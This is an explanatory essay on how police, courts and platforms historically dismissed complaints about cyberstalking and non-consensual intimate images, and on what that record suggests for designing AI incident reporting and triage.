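# Why institutions dismiss new technological harms, and what this means for AI incident reporting

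## Novel harms, reporting channels and triage

A novel technological harm is an injury that a new technology makes possible, or much easier to inflict, before institutions have settled names, rules or routines for it. Examples include stalking by email in the 1990s and posting a former partner's nude photographs on the web in the 2000s. In *Addressing Cyber Harassment*, the law professor Danielle Citron (2015) recalls that when she began writing about online abuse in 2007, commentators regarded it as "no big deal" and victims were told to toughen up or go offline. Police forces, courts and internet companies dismissed many complaints in much the same way, but later came to treat the same conduct as serious. People now bring complaints about artificial intelligence to some of those institutions and to a few newer ones, such as chatbot companies' safety teams.

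### The path of a complaint

A hypothetical case shows where a complaint can get lost. Over five weeks, Marta, who runs a primary school office, receives messages from about forty strangers who write as if they already know her. Someone has set up a chatbot with her name and photograph that flirts with anyone who messages it and tells them which street she lives on. Two men have come to her door. Nobody has threatened her, and she does not know who set up the chatbot.

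For the first week, Marta takes the messages for spam. People can live with an injury for a long time without recognizing it as one. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) calls this recognition "naming", which means saying to oneself that an experience has been injurious. It gives the example of shipyard workers who installed insulation and took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease and a ground for compensation only when they stopped taking this for granted.

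A person can name a harm in this sense and still have no word for it. By the second week Marta knows that something is wrong, but "stalking" doesn't seem to fit, since nobody follows her around, and neither does "fraud", since nobody has taken any money. Without a word, she has trouble even searching for help. She also has to decide whom to hold responsible, a step Felstiner and colleagues call blaming. The candidates are the unknown person who set up the bot, the website that hosts it and the company whose model writes the replies. The last step, claiming, is to take the grievance to whoever seems responsible and ask for a remedy.

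So Marta has to find someone to tell, which can be hard. The U.S. Attorney General's *Cyberstalking* (1999) found that some internet providers' complaint procedures were difficult to locate. Suppose she gives up on the website and goes to a police station. The officer has to believe her, when all she has is an odd story and a phone full of mostly polite messages. Then he has to choose a category on a form with boxes for threats, harassment and identity theft, each of which fits a little. The form is built around single events, so it has no place for harm that comes from the whole series of messages. Lawyers call such a series a course of conduct, meaning acts that are harmful together even if each looks minor alone.

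Once a complaint has a category, it is ranked by priority. Marta's ranks near the bottom because it involves no physical injury, lost money or suspect. The two men at her door should move it up, but only if she thinks to mention them and the officer writes them down. Someone then has to trace the account or get the bot taken offline, and the police and the website may well refer her to each other. Finally, someone has to record the case so that others can find it. If the officer enters it as "advice given", anyone who later tries to count the people chatbots have impersonated will miss it.

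The choice of category can greatly change a count. About 2.7 million people were stalked with technology in 2019, according to the US Justice Department's national survey of stalking, which its Office on Violence Against Women (2022) passed to Congress. The figure is about 936,000 under a narrower definition of cyberstalking that excludes phone calls, voice messages and texts.

Felstiner and colleagues held that only a small fraction of injurious experiences ever become disputes, and that most of the rest drop out early, before any official hears of them. They concluded that free lawyers and small claims courts, which help people at the late stages, may mostly add to the advantages of those who have already got that far. The same worry applies to a better complaint form for AI harm, which Marta would never have opened in her first week. Their scheme is probably too simple, though. *The dynamic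 and iterative pre-dispute phases*, a later review of 572 articles that apply or cite it, describes many sorting mechanisms and a process in which people can return to earlier stages. Marta might learn the word "impersonation" from the very officer who turns her away, and use it to start again somewhere else.

### Channels, triage and the reports that never arrive

A reporting channel consists of the means of making a report, such as a web form, and the process by which others receive it, answer it and pass it on. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe systems that let companies, users, victims and anyone else who knows of an incident report it to the institutions responsible for AI products or for overseeing them. Such systems are still needed when companies use automated monitoring. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026),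 in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. They add that some harms, especially diffuse ones, may come to light only if the people affected report them.

Severity triage means sorting reports by how serious and urgent they are before the facts are fully known. It is easily confused with judging whether a report is true. Sidhu and colleagues list the two as separate jobs: telling false positives from genuine incidents, and assigning each alert a severity level that routes it to the right response. An officer who half-believes Marta may rank her complaint low because he doubts it, when he should ask how bad the situation is if she is right. Both judgements are harder with a novel harm, because nobody handling the report has seen how such cases tend to end.

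Under-reporting is the gap between the harms that happen and the harms that reach a given record. Anyone measuring it has to specify the record, because a victim may tell a friend, a helpline and a website and still be missing from the police figures. In the survey from the Office on Violence Against Women, 29% of all stalking victims in 2019 had reported to the police. Among those whose stalker used only technology, the share was 23%, up from 16% three years earlier. Of the technology-only victims who did not report to the police, 43% said the matter was not important enough, 33% said the police couldn't do anything, and 15% said the police wouldn't help (victims could give several reasons).

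Those answers are hard to interpret. Some of the 43% were surely right that the matter was minor, but others may have absorbed the common view that online harassment is minor, and the survey data can't separate the two groups. It seems clear that many reports are lost before any institution has had the chance to turn anyone away, even if this is partly because people expect to be turned away.

### Dismissal and justified rejection

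Dismissal here means closing, refusing, downgrading or ignoring a report without examining the harm it describes. If the officer tells Marta to block the numbers without investigating, he has dismissed her complaint. He would be rejecting it, and rightly, if he investigated and found that the strangers were answering a dating profile she had posted herself and forgotten. Receiving bodies have to reject many reports, so a high rejection rate is not by itself evidence that they are handling reports badly.

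American police have long had a rule for dismissing complaints. *Classifying & Scoring Procedures*, a set of training slides on the national crime-counting programme, allows an agency to declare a complaint "unfounded" if it later determines that the complaint was false or baseless. For example, a neighbour might report a burglary, and officers might establish that the man climbing through the window owned the house and had locked himself out. Under the same rule, an agency cannot declare a complaint unfounded just because the stolen property was worth little, the victim refused to cooperate, or the police failed to make an arrest. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Unfounded Sexual Assaults*, a training brief from the US Justice Department, also describes a complete and impartial investigation as part of reaching such a finding accurately.

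In the system the slides describe, an unfounded complaint stays in the column of offences reported and the agency subtracts it in a separate column, so an outsider can see how many complaints the police rejected. A complaint that an officer dismisses at the counter may appear in neither column. Because dismissals often leave no record, while justified rejections tend to, much of the evidence on dismissal has to come from victims' own accounts, surveys and official inquiries.

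Some cases are harder to classify. An officer may study Marta's messages carefully and conclude that no law in the state covers them. This is a reasoned rejection because he has examined the harm, and it is up to the legislature to close the gap. A company may get ten thousand reports a day but have staff to read only two thousand. Closing the rest unread is still dismissal, although it would be unfair to attribute it to indifference.

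### Two ways of getting it wrong

Any body that receives reports can ignore a real harm, or it can act on a false or trivial one. Both are wrong decisions, whereas dismissal is a fault in how a decision is reached, and it can occur even when the decision is right. A careful investigator sometimes misses a real harm without having dismissed the report, while one who closes every report unread has dismissed them all, even though closing those without substance was the correct decision.

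With a fixed amount of information, an institution that misses fewer real harms will also pursue more false alarms. If Marta's police station opens an inquiry whenever strangers send someone unwanted messages, it will catch her case but also many mix-ups and quarrels, and people with urgent cases will wait longer. The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public archive, face a similar problem when they decide which stories to admit. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) warns against a threshold so high that only severe injury qualifies, and against one so low that every software defect becomes an incident. Reducing both errors together requires learning more about each case, which takes time and staff.

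When the police ignore a real harm, the victim suffers it, usually in private, and the police may never learn that they were wrong. When they act on a false report, someone is questioned or loses an account without cause, and that person has every reason to complain loudly. Legislatures, schools and police forces have at times made this second error on a larger scale, responding to exaggerated fears of a new technology with bans and arrests that the danger did not justify. A history that collected only the ignored warnings would wrongly suggest that institutions should believe every alarm.

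### Cyberstalking, intimate images and AI incidents

Cyberstalking is repeated harassment or threats against one person by electronic means. The U.S. Attorney General acknowledged in 1999 that no definition was universally accepted, and two decades later the Office on Violence Against Women still could not cite a uniform one. Its survey counts a course of conduct when someone commits at least two unwanted acts, whether the same or different, and either the victim feels fear or substantial distress or a reasonable person would feel fear.

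Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images made or shared without the consent of the person they show. It includes images made with AI, which don't require an original nude photograph. The older popular name, "revenge porn", is misleading because it implies that the motive is revenge and that the victim did something to provoke it. Citron prefers "nonconsensual pornography".

An AI incident is an event or series of events in which an AI system contributed to harm. Definitions differ on whether to include near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim include them. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* limits incidents to actual harm and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard". Atherton and McGregor count what they call near harm, but only if something outside the system prevented the harm.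 For example, it is near harm when a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not when the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because that safeguard is part of the system.

To judge whether AI was involved enough to matter, they also ask whether the harm would probably have happened in substantially the same way without the system. Marta's case shows how hard this test can be to apply. A man with enough free time could have impersonated her in chat rooms himself, and in the 1990s men did that to women they knew. But a bot can keep up forty conversations at once, all night, which arguably makes it a different kind of harm. Much of the difficulty with novel harms arises because an official can nearly always describe the complaint as an old nuisance with a new tool.

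### Dates, and the question they raise

California enacted the first specific stalking law in the United States in 1990. In 1996 Congress passed Section 230, which protects online platforms from most liability for what their users post, and in 1999 the Attorney General issued a report on cyberstalking. In 2005 New Jersey was the only state that banned disclosing nude images without consent. By 2015, 25 states had made it a crime, by Citron's count, and in 2025 Congress passed a federal law on such images, the Take It Down Act. Reporting duties for AI arrived faster. Sidhu and colleagues trace them through the European Union's AI Act of 2024, California's SB 53 of 2025 and New York's RAISE Act, finalized in 2026.

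This record is an uncertain guide to how institutions will treat reports of harm from AI and what they should build in response, partly because its cases are selected. It consists largely of complaints that institutions first dismissed and later took seriously. Hardly anyone has written the history of the complaints they were right to dismiss.

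## How police handled cyberstalking and intimate-image complaints

Two official inquiries describe in some detail how police handled complaints of online stalking. The U.S. Attorney General published the first in August 1999. Her staff informally surveyed prosecutors' offices and collected accounts that victims volunteered, and the report calls its evidence largely anecdotal. The second, by the police inspectorate for England and Wales (HMICFRS, 2024), has firmer evidence. After stalking charities made a formal complaint about the police, inspectors read 530 randomly chosen case files from six English forces, though the sample was not large or systematic enough to represent the whole country.

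### Intake

In 1999, most American police agencies had never investigated or prosecuted a cyberstalking case, as far as the Attorney General's staff could tell. Officers told some victims to come back if the stalker confronted or threatened them offline. In several cases, they simply told victims to turn off their computers.

In one case the report describes, a woman complained to her local police that a man was posting messages on the web claiming that her nine-year-old daughter was available for sex. The messages gave the family's home telephone number and invited calls at any hour, and many people called. The parents went back to the police repeatedly, and the police advised them to change their number. Eventually the parents contacted the FBI, which opened an investigation. The local force had no computer expert, and the officer handling the complaint had never been on the internet.

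A new number would have stopped the calls, at least for a while, but the advertisement would have stayed up and its author could have written another. The officer apparently dealt with the part of the complaint he understood, the nuisance calls. He would probably have given different advice if the man had pinned the same notice to a lamp post.

Police filed no report on some other complaints. The Violence Against Women Office's *Stalking and Domestic Violence* (2001), a report to Congress, includes the account of a stalking victim whom officers visited many times. They listened to her and took notes, but she found out later that they had never filed a report.

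By 2023 England had had specific stalking offences for more than a decade. Yet only one of the six police forces that HMICFRS inspected had a code for stalking in its control room, where most complaints arrive. Operators in the other five had to log the call as domestic abuse, harassment or something else. One force searched its 2022 logs and found the word "stalking" in 4,000 incidents, although it had recorded only 2,400 stalking offences that year. Part of that gap probably arose because callers use the word loosely and may ring several times about one offence. An earlier check by the inspectors, covering 22 forces, is stronger evidence of under-recording. They found 477 reported offences that police should have recorded as stalking. Police had recorded 296 of these correctly, 67 as some other crime and 114 not at all.

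### Forty messages

An officer who accepts a complaint has to choose an offence, and most offences describe a single act. But stalking in English law requires a course of conduct, which for one victim means conduct on at least two occasions, so an officer can't establish it from one message. The more serious form also requires that the victim feared violence at least twice, or suffered serious alarm or distress that substantially affected her daily life.

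Suppose Helen receives forty messages in eight weeks from a man she once went out with. Twenty-eight are bland remarks such as "good morning" or "nice coat". Seven mention somewhere she has been that day. Four come from new accounts after she has blocked the old ones, and the last is a photograph of her front door. She rings the police four times, and each time a different officer looks only at the latest message. The first reads "nice coat" and sees no offence. The second reads a greeting from an unfamiliar account and tells her to block it. The third reads "how was the dentist?" and finds it odd but polite. The fourth sees a picture of a house, taken from a public street.

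Each officer is arguably right about the message in front of him, but the police now have four closed incidents that each contain little evidence. An officer who read all forty messages in order would see that the man knows the woman's movements, has kept contacting her after she cut him off, and has been to her home. Reading them all could also clear the man. If most were about picking up their child from school, the officer would have good reason to see the case as a quarrel between separated parents. Reading the whole series would take perhaps an hour, and a call handler has a few minutes.

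In *Coercive Control* (2007), the sociologist Evan Stark argued that police and courts measured domestic violence by the injury done in each assault. But most of the assaults were minor, and the harm lay in their frequency and in the intimidation, isolation, and control over money, clothes and telephone calls that accompanied them. Officials who judged each incident separately saw a series of petty offences and missed that the victim had lost much of her freedom. Stark was writing about partners, who have more power to control someone's day than a stranger who sends messages, but officials make the same error if they judge each of the stranger's messages separately.

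Police files contain real cases like Helen's. One English force audited its own records and found the case of a woman who had reported her former partner several times in a month. Officers had opened five records, all classified as non-crime domestic incidents. The auditors read the five together and found offences of assault and malicious communications, as well as an apparent course of stalking. The force had recorded none of these crimes, but it had recorded the man's counter-allegation as an assault, with her as the suspect.

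The same thing happened with court orders forbidding contact with a victim. Breaching such an order can be a crime, so an officer can record the breach and stop there. The inspectors found that police had failed to recognize a further offence of stalking in 35 of 72 such cases. They also looked at 60 cases recorded as malicious communications, an offence that can consist of a single message. Five of these should have been recorded as stalking, six as harassment and one as controlling behaviour. They did not fault the choice of offence in the other 48, so this label is often the right one.

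When officers chose between the two grades of stalking, they mostly erred toward the lesser offence, whereas mere confusion would have led to mistakes in both directions. Of 190 cases recorded as the lesser offence, 16 belonged in the more serious category, while only one of the 194 cases recorded as serious belonged in the lesser. The choice matters because the lesser offence carries a six-month time limit and officers investigating it need a magistrate's warrant to search a home for evidence.

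### A new offence and 783 police officers and staff

One remedy is to create an offence that fits, as England and Wales did in April 2015, when it became a crime to disclose private sexual photographs or films without the consent of the person shown and with intent to cause distress. Two years later Bond and Tyrrell (2018), in *Understanding Revenge Pornography*, tested how well the police knew the new law. They asked forces to circulate a 17-question online questionnaire and advertised it on the website of the College of Policing, the professional body for police. Of the 783 people who responded, about 40% were constables and 36% were police staff. Participation was voluntary, so the results may not represent the police as a whole. If people with an interest in the subject were more likely to respond, the true level of knowledge was lower than the survey suggests.

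Of those who answered, 94.7% had received no formal training in investigating such cases. Bond and Tyrrell also gave them five short scenarios, based on real calls to a national helpline, and asked whether each was illegal.

| Scenario | Covered by the 2015 offence, according to Bond and Tyrrell | Respondents who thought it illegal |
|---|---|---|
| During a divorce, one partner sends sexual images of the other by WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger | Yes | 96.2% |
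| A man edits his ex-girlfriend's profile picture to show her naked and engaged in sexual activity | No | 66% |
| Attackers film a rape and circulate the film online | Yes | 34.7% |
| A friend takes sexual images from a man's phone and posts them online | Yes | 49.6% |
| Someone posts pictures of a woman in her underwear | No | 30% |

Nearly all respondents answered correctly about the divorce, the situation that the name "revenge porn" brings to mind. They did much worse on scenarios that were less like it. Some of their answers are more defensible than their marks suggest. The offence requires an intention to cause distress, and the fourth scenario doesn't give the friend's motive. An officer who thought the rape film fell outside this law might still have investigated the rape and treated the film as evidence. The survey is therefore better evidence of confusion about the offence than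 of how these officers would have handled a real complaint.

Victims' accounts suggest that the confusion did affect how police handled complaints. The *Image-Based Sexual Abuse Report 2018* (2018), from North Yorkshire's Police, Fire and Crime Commissioner, the elected official who oversees the county's police, draws on a survey of 92 victims. One was told that hers was a case of "embarrassment", and nothing more happened. In some incidents the police took no further action because they did not regard the motive as revenge. The commissioner recruited respondents partly through a campaign for victims' anonymity, which may have attracted people with a grievance, and nobody checked their accounts against police files.

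The new law had some effect. Police forces that answered a BBC request recorded 1,861 offences under it in 2015/16 and 3,307 in 2017/18. Bond and Tyrrell ran no survey before 2015, so they can't show how much officers had learned. But two years after Parliament created the offence, nearly all their respondents still had no formal training in how to investigate it.

### Investigation and closure

To prove who sent a message, police usually need an internet company's records or the suspect's device. In Bond and Tyrrell's survey, 80.6% of respondents said they would not know how to contact internet companies for evidence. A quarter had no confidence in their ability to gather evidence in an intimate-image case, and another 45% had limited confidence.

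American officers in 1999 also faced legal obstacles. If a stalker got his internet access from a cable company, federal law required that he be notified before police could obtain his records, which would have alerted him to the investigation. Police in other states were often reluctant to help when the stalking consisted only of emails.

The English inspectors found that officers often did not try to get the evidence. Of the 384 stalking cases the inspectors read, 123 had an online element, and officers had sent devices for analysis in eight of those. Officers had searched premises in 19 of the 384. The inspectors also read cases of breached court orders, which brought the total to 470, and judged 164 of the investigations not good enough. They found signs that officers had openly minimized or trivialized the behaviour in 46 cases. So in most of the poor investigations, officers had failed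 to take steps such as taking a statement or collecting security-camera footage, but had written nothing that the inspectors counted as dismissive.

In one case, a woman received sexually explicit and insulting WhatsApp messages from an unknown number. One said that the sender had seen her car parked at the local fire station. The officer did not try to identify the number's owner, and the police told her to block it. The officer noted on the file, "The victim is a professional, and capable of safeguarding herself." The police then closed the case.

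Advice to block the sender is the modern form of "turn off your computer", and both can keep the victim from seeing threats. The Attorney General's report pointed out in 1999 that a victim who filters out threats may learn of them only when the stalker arrives to carry them out. In another of the English cases, an officer told the victim not to block the man on social media, because he might then turn up at her house.

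Some complaints never reached an investigator. One officer who closed a case wrote that sending anyone to speak to the suspect would "not be proportionate in current climate of demand & available resources", and added that the risk was not there. Police forces do have too few staff to pursue every complaint, but the judgement about risk is more doubtful. A force has to identify the risks in each case before it can use them to decide which complaints to pursue. The inspectors saw some risk of serious harm or homicide in 297 of the 470 cases, but found evidence that the police had identified all the risks in only 66 of those 297.

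Few complaints end in a charge. For intimate images, the share of recorded offences that led to a charge fell from 14% in 2015/16 to 7% in 2017/18, according to BBC figures cited by the North Yorkshire PFCC. Because recorded offences rose by 78%, the number of charges fell only slightly, from roughly 260 to 230. Complainants withdrew about one allegation in three. In North Yorkshire, the reasons for not charging included failure to prove an intention to cause harm, suspects outside the UK, and victims who withdrew because they lacked support or had resumed the relationship. Several of the latest cases there were still waiting for prosecutors or forensic work, so the most recent rate was bound to look low.

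For many kinds of crime, most reports do not lead to a charge, so a charge rate of 7% does not by itself show that police were neglecting these complaints in particular. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* gives a rate of 13.0% for offences involving a knife and 7.5% for the equivalent offences without one. Of the 92 respondents in the North Yorkshire survey, 22 had gone to the police and three had seen their case prosecuted. None was satisfied with how the police and courts had handled it.

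### How dismissal keeps the count low

The 1999 report shows large differences between places in how often cyberstalking came to the authorities' attention. Electronic messages were involved in about 20% of the roughly 600 cases handled by a stalking unit in the Los Angeles District Attorney's office. Electronic threats and harassment made up almost 40% of the caseload of a New York police computer crime unit, and nearly all of those cases had arisen in the previous three or four years. The attorney general's office in one midwestern state received about one inquiry a week about cyberstalking and knew of about a dozen prosecutions in the past year, while the equivalent offices in neighbouring states had never received an inquiry.

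Specialist units exist to attract cyberstalking cases, so their caseloads can't show how common the crime was. The comparison between neighbouring states is better evidence of how police handled complaints. Cyberstalking rates are unlikely to have differed much between them, so the difference in recorded cases probably reflects whether victims thought it worth calling the police and whether the police recognized the complaint when they did.

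Police dismissal of cyberstalking can sustain itself. Some women don't report it because they expect the police to laugh at them, and when others do, officers may not record their complaints. The chief of police then sees almost no cyberstalking in the annual figures and spends the training budget on burglary. An officer who has never handled such a case sends the next victim away, and her friends hear about it and may decide not to report either. This can happen without anyone being malicious, and the chief is following the evidence he has.

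The Attorney General's staff believed that most victims did not report, either because they thought the conduct was not yet criminal or because they expected that the police would not take them seriously. Of the 69 people in the North Yorkshire survey who had not gone to the police, about half suspected that the police would do nothing. Only 7% said that nothing would persuade them to report.

American survey data give a rougher test of the idea that pessimism about the police keeps victims from reporting, and the results are mixed. Among people whose stalker used only traditional methods, such as following them, the share who reported to the police fell from 39% in 2016 to 30% in 2019, according to the survey published by the Office on Violence Against Women. Over the same period, the share of non-reporters in that group who thought the police couldn't do anything rose from 21% to 39%, which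 fits the idea. But among victims of technology-only stalking, reporting rose although non-reporters were about as pessimistic as before (31% in 2016 and 33% in 2019). Something else must have led more of these victims to report, perhaps a growing sense that online stalking is a crime. In 2006 victims reported about 40% of stalking to the police, according to the US Department of Justice's *Stalking Victimization in the United States*. That is a higher share than in 2019, but the comparison is unreliable because officials redesigned the survey in between.

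Evidence that low counts lead to inaction is harder to find. English forces are supposed to flag any crime with an online element, partly so that the Home Office can direct money to digital forensics and training. Officers had used the flag in only 36 of the 123 online cases that the inspectors read. One force flagged 7.3% of its stalking offences in a year as online. After checking a sample of 50, it put the true figure nearer 16%, or higher if text messages counted. Four of the six forces gave no estimate of online stalking in their annual statements of demand. It is reasonable to infer that forces underfund what they do not count, though some might have had no money for it anyway. A low count can also be accurate, and some early estimates of the hidden total had no traceable source.

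A force that breaks this pattern will look worse for a time. The police chiefs' council for England and Wales reported that forces expected recorded stalking to rise as more victims came forward and officers got better at recognizing it (NPCC, 2025). A chief who had promised to bring the figures down would have trouble explaining the increase.

### Forces that did better

One English police force handled the same complaint twice, with very different results. The inspectors had sent 27 cases back to five forces because victims still seemed to be at risk or officers had missed evidence. In one of these cases, the force assigned a new investigator, fitted an alarm and window locks at the victim's home, and quickly arrested the suspect. He pleaded guilty to the more serious stalking offence at his first court appearance and was sentenced to four years in prison. The inspectors presumably published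 this case because it went well, but it shows that the first investigation did not fail for lack of a provable crime.

The Los Angeles authorities dealt with a case much like that of the nine-year-old girl. A former security guard impersonated a woman who had rejected him, posting her address and telephone number online with messages saying that she fantasized about being raped. Men came to her door on at least six occasions. Prosecutors obtained a guilty plea in April 1999. They had a new state law that covered online stalking and a team of police and prosecutors with suitable computers and advanced training. It is impossible to tell from one case whether the law or the team mattered more. The New York unit taught officers how chat rooms worked, how to preserve electronic evidence and how to draft the warrants and subpoenas needed to obtain it.

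The Violence Against Women Office reported that only one of 204 police agencies surveyed in large jurisdictions in November 1997 had a specialized stalking unit. More than a third gave serving officers no training in stalking. The few specialized units that researchers visited took only the most serious cases and spent much of their effort teaching other officials to recognize the rest.

Useful responses did not always need a specialist unit. In two cases of email harassment, a federal prosecutor asked an FBI agent to visit the sender and explain that the behaviour might be criminal, and the harassment stopped both times. The English inspectors praised a case in which an ordinary response officer arrested a man who had sent his former partner messages over two weeks, and secured bail conditions to protect her. The officer's supervisor had set out clear lines of investigation, reviewed progress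 and hurried the forensic work along. But supervision was not good enough in 191 of the 470 cases.

At West Midlands Police, a team of six officers and staff, with two supervisors, searched the crime and custody records every day for stalking that colleagues had logged as something else, and put a note on the file to alert the investigator. This is probably the most transferable idea in the inspection, because it catches complaints from victims who never used the word "stalking". The inspectors did not publish results for each force, so we cannot tell whether West Midlands victims fared better. Although five of the six forces had at least one person working only on stalking, more than a third of the investigations were inadequate.

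The inspectors concluded that trained investigators handled stalking better than frontline officers, who had carried out 49 of the 67 inadequate investigations into the lesser offence. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because frontline officers also handled most of the cases. In one force they handled 49 of the 67 stalking offences examined, coincidentally the same proportion. Training may well help, but a fair comparison needs the failure rate for each group.

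Police forces have since invested heavily in stalking training. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) reported that by January 2025 police in England and Wales had completed the national online stalking course 88,879 times, up 800% since 2023. The council also acknowledged that there was still no accredited method for assessing risk in every type of stalking case, and that one of the most common police record systems still could not list stalking as a searchable secondary offence. In September 2025 the charity that had brought the original complaint said it was deeply concerned by inconsistencies between forces (Jacques, 2025, *‘Widespread inconsistencies’ remain one year on from stalking super-complaint findings*).

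## How courts and legislatures classified online abuse

Police can close a complaint without investigating it, but judges usually have to consider a case before ruling on it. In several leading American cases on online abuse, judges assumed that everything the victim alleged was true and still found no remedy. A judge who "dismisses" a case in the legal sense, by ending it early, may have examined the harm carefully. A rough test of whether a ruling reflects legal principle or indifference is whether the court would have ruled the same way if it had thought the harm as grave as the victim did.

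### Three charges against Ian Barber

New York prosecutors alleged that in July 2013, without his girlfriend's permission, Ian Barber posted naked pictures of her on his Twitter account and sent them to her employer and her sister. They charged him with three offences. In *People v Barber*, Judge Statsinger (2014) called the conduct "reprehensible" but dismissed all three charges. The case was apparently the first in which a New York court considered criminal charges over "revenge porn".

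Prosecutors must prove every element of a crime, and in New York a charge fails if it does not allege facts to support each one. Aggravated harassment requires the defendant to communicate with someone, intending to harass, annoy, threaten or alarm. New York courts had read this to mean communication with the complainant, and Barber had not sent his girlfriend anything. She saw the pictures on his account, and her employer and sister apparently showed her the ones he had sent them.

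The judge compared two earlier cases. In 2000, a court applied the offence to a man who had put suggestive photographs of his former girlfriend on a website, with her address, her telephone number and a suggestion that strangers contact her for sex. Strangers rang her, and the court held that he had used them to make the calls. In 1985, another court overturned the conviction of a man who had distributed printed material accusing someone of homosexuality and dishonest business dealings, because he never sent it to that person. Barber's conduct was closer to the 1985 case. Under this rule, a man who humiliates a woman in front of people she knows does not commit the offence unless he communicates with her, directly or through others.

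The charge of disseminating an unlawful surveillance image failed for a different reason. That offence dates from 2003 and deals with hidden cameras. Prosecutors must show that someone obtained the picture unlawfully, for instance by secretly filming a person undressing, and that the defendant knew this when he passed it on. Prosecutors did not say in the charge how Barber got the pictures. If his girlfriend had posed for them, the offence could not cover his posting them, however much it harmed her.

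The offence of public display of offensive sexual material dates from 1971, and the statute lists shop windows, newsstands, billboards and similar places. Statsinger held that a Twitter post was not a public display, because people had to subscribe to the service or go looking for the picture. He also found that the charge alleged only nudity, while the law required a picture that appealed predominantly to a "prurient interest in sex". C.A. Goldberg's *NYS First Revenge Porn Case Dismissed*, a post from a victims' law firm, ridicules the point about Twitter. Anyone could join the service for free, and at least 170 million people had. The criticism is fair, but the charge would still have failed because it alleged only nudity.

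The decision seems to rest on the principle that courts may not convict people of crimes that legislators have not defined, so even a judge horrified by what Barber had done should have reached the same result. Prosecutors may deserve some of the blame. Statsinger considered whether Barber had committed harassment by sending the pictures to the employer and the sister, but found that the charge contained too few facts to proceed on that theory.

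A harassment conviction would probably not have lasted, because three months later New York's highest court struck down the provision in *People v. Golb*. The defendant had attacked the reputations of several Dead Sea Scrolls scholars, according to *Aggravated Harassment 2nd Degree Ruled Unconstitutional*, a defence lawyer's summary. The New York Appellate Digest (2014) reports that the court objected to the law because it made any communication intended to annoy a crime.

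In August 2014 New York closed a loophole in its existing criminal law. C.A. Goldberg pointed out that this did not ban revenge porn, although some politicians announced that it had. By 2018 prosecutors in New York City could charge unlawful disclosure of an intimate image as a separate offence, as they did in *People v. Sime* (2018) in the New York City Criminal Court.

### What Zeran told AOL and Herrick told Grindr

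Victims who cannot get a prosecution may try to sue the platform. Section 230 usually stops them, because it bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided.

The leading case began on 25 April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing. Someone used an America Online (AOL) bulletin board to advertise T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack, and told buyers to ring "Ken" at the home number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with the advertisement. Zeran received angry calls, including death threats. He could not change the number because he ran his business on it. He rang AOL the same day, and an employee promised that the company would remove the post but said it would not print a retraction. More posts appeared over the next few days. Zeran kept ringing, and AOL told him it would soon close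 the account used to post them. By 30 April he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes.

Zeran sued AOL for taking too long to remove defamatory posts about him. Under ordinary libel law, a bookseller is liable for a libel in a book he stocks only if he knows about it. Zeran argued that AOL was like a bookseller and knew about the posts because he had reported them. In *Zeran v. America Online*, Wilkinson (1997), writing for a federal appeals court, rejected this argument. He reasoned that once a service learns of a defamatory post, it has to decide whether to keep, edit or withdraw it, as a publisher does. Section 230 therefore protected AOL even after Zeran had notified it, when a bookseller would have lost his protection.

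Wilkinson also had a practical objection to holding websites liable for libel they have been told about. Suppose a restaurant owner tells a website that a customer's bad review is libellous. The site has to investigate, form a legal opinion and decide quickly, and it may get thousands of such complaints. If the owner can sue when the review stays up, but nobody can sue when it comes down, the site will remove it even if every word is true. The site will also have a reason not to look for abuse, since anything its staff find will count as knowledge. FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* argues that the court misread the statute, and calls it ironic that judges saw a broad free-speech purpose in a provision designed to encourage screening, but the incentives Wilkinson described are a real problem on either reading.

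Matthew Herrick's case was a harder test of the rule. From October 2016, his former boyfriend posted profiles in Herrick's name on Grindr, a dating app for gay and bisexual men. The profiles advertised an interest in rape fantasies and encouraged men to come to Herrick's home or workplace. Herrick said about 1,100 users had responded by the end of March 2017. The former boyfriend told some of them to expect Herrick to resist as part of the role play. Herrick and others reported the profiles about 100 times, and he said they received only automated replies.

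A state court ordered Grindr to disable the accounts, but the case then moved to federal court, where the judge refused to extend the order and later dismissed the lawsuit in *Herrick v. Grindr* (Caproni, 2018). Herrick had tried to avoid Section 230 by arguing that Grindr was a defective product because it lacked software that could have spotted his photograph on new profiles. Caproni reasoned that such features mattered only because they would help Grindr keep out or remove other people's content, which is a publisher's job.

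Herrick also argued that a company is more accountable once it knows that people are using its service for crime or sexual violence. He relied on a case in which an appeals court let a victim sue the owner of a modelling website for failure to warn. The owner allegedly knew that two men were using the site to find women to rape. Caproni found that case different because the men had posted nothing on the site and the company had learned of them from an outside source, while the warning Herrick wanted would have concerned what Grindr's own users posted.

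Herrick also lost on appeal. In *Herrick v. Grindr LLC* (2019), three Second Circuit judges held that Section 230 barred claims about the company's allegedly inadequate response to his complaints. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in a one-line order (*Herrick v. Grindr LLC*, 2019). Herrick's many reports therefore gave him no stronger legal claim than a single report would have.

Grindr's defenders give a different account of those reports. According to Reason's *Suit Against Grindr Over Harassment Is Part of a Trending Assault*, the company blocked the impersonating profiles but could not stop a determined man from making new ones. Stronger measures would have included scanning private messages and banning software that hides a user's location. Nobody established which account was right, because the case ended before either side had to produce evidence. By ending cases this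 early, the immunity makes it harder to find out how platforms handle reports.

Caproni gave other reasons that would have weakened Herrick's case even without Section 230. In its terms, Grindr reserved the right to remove abusive content but did not promise to do so. And under New York law, failing to respond properly to harassment complaints is not ordinarily "outrageous" enough to support a claim for intentionally causing emotional distress.

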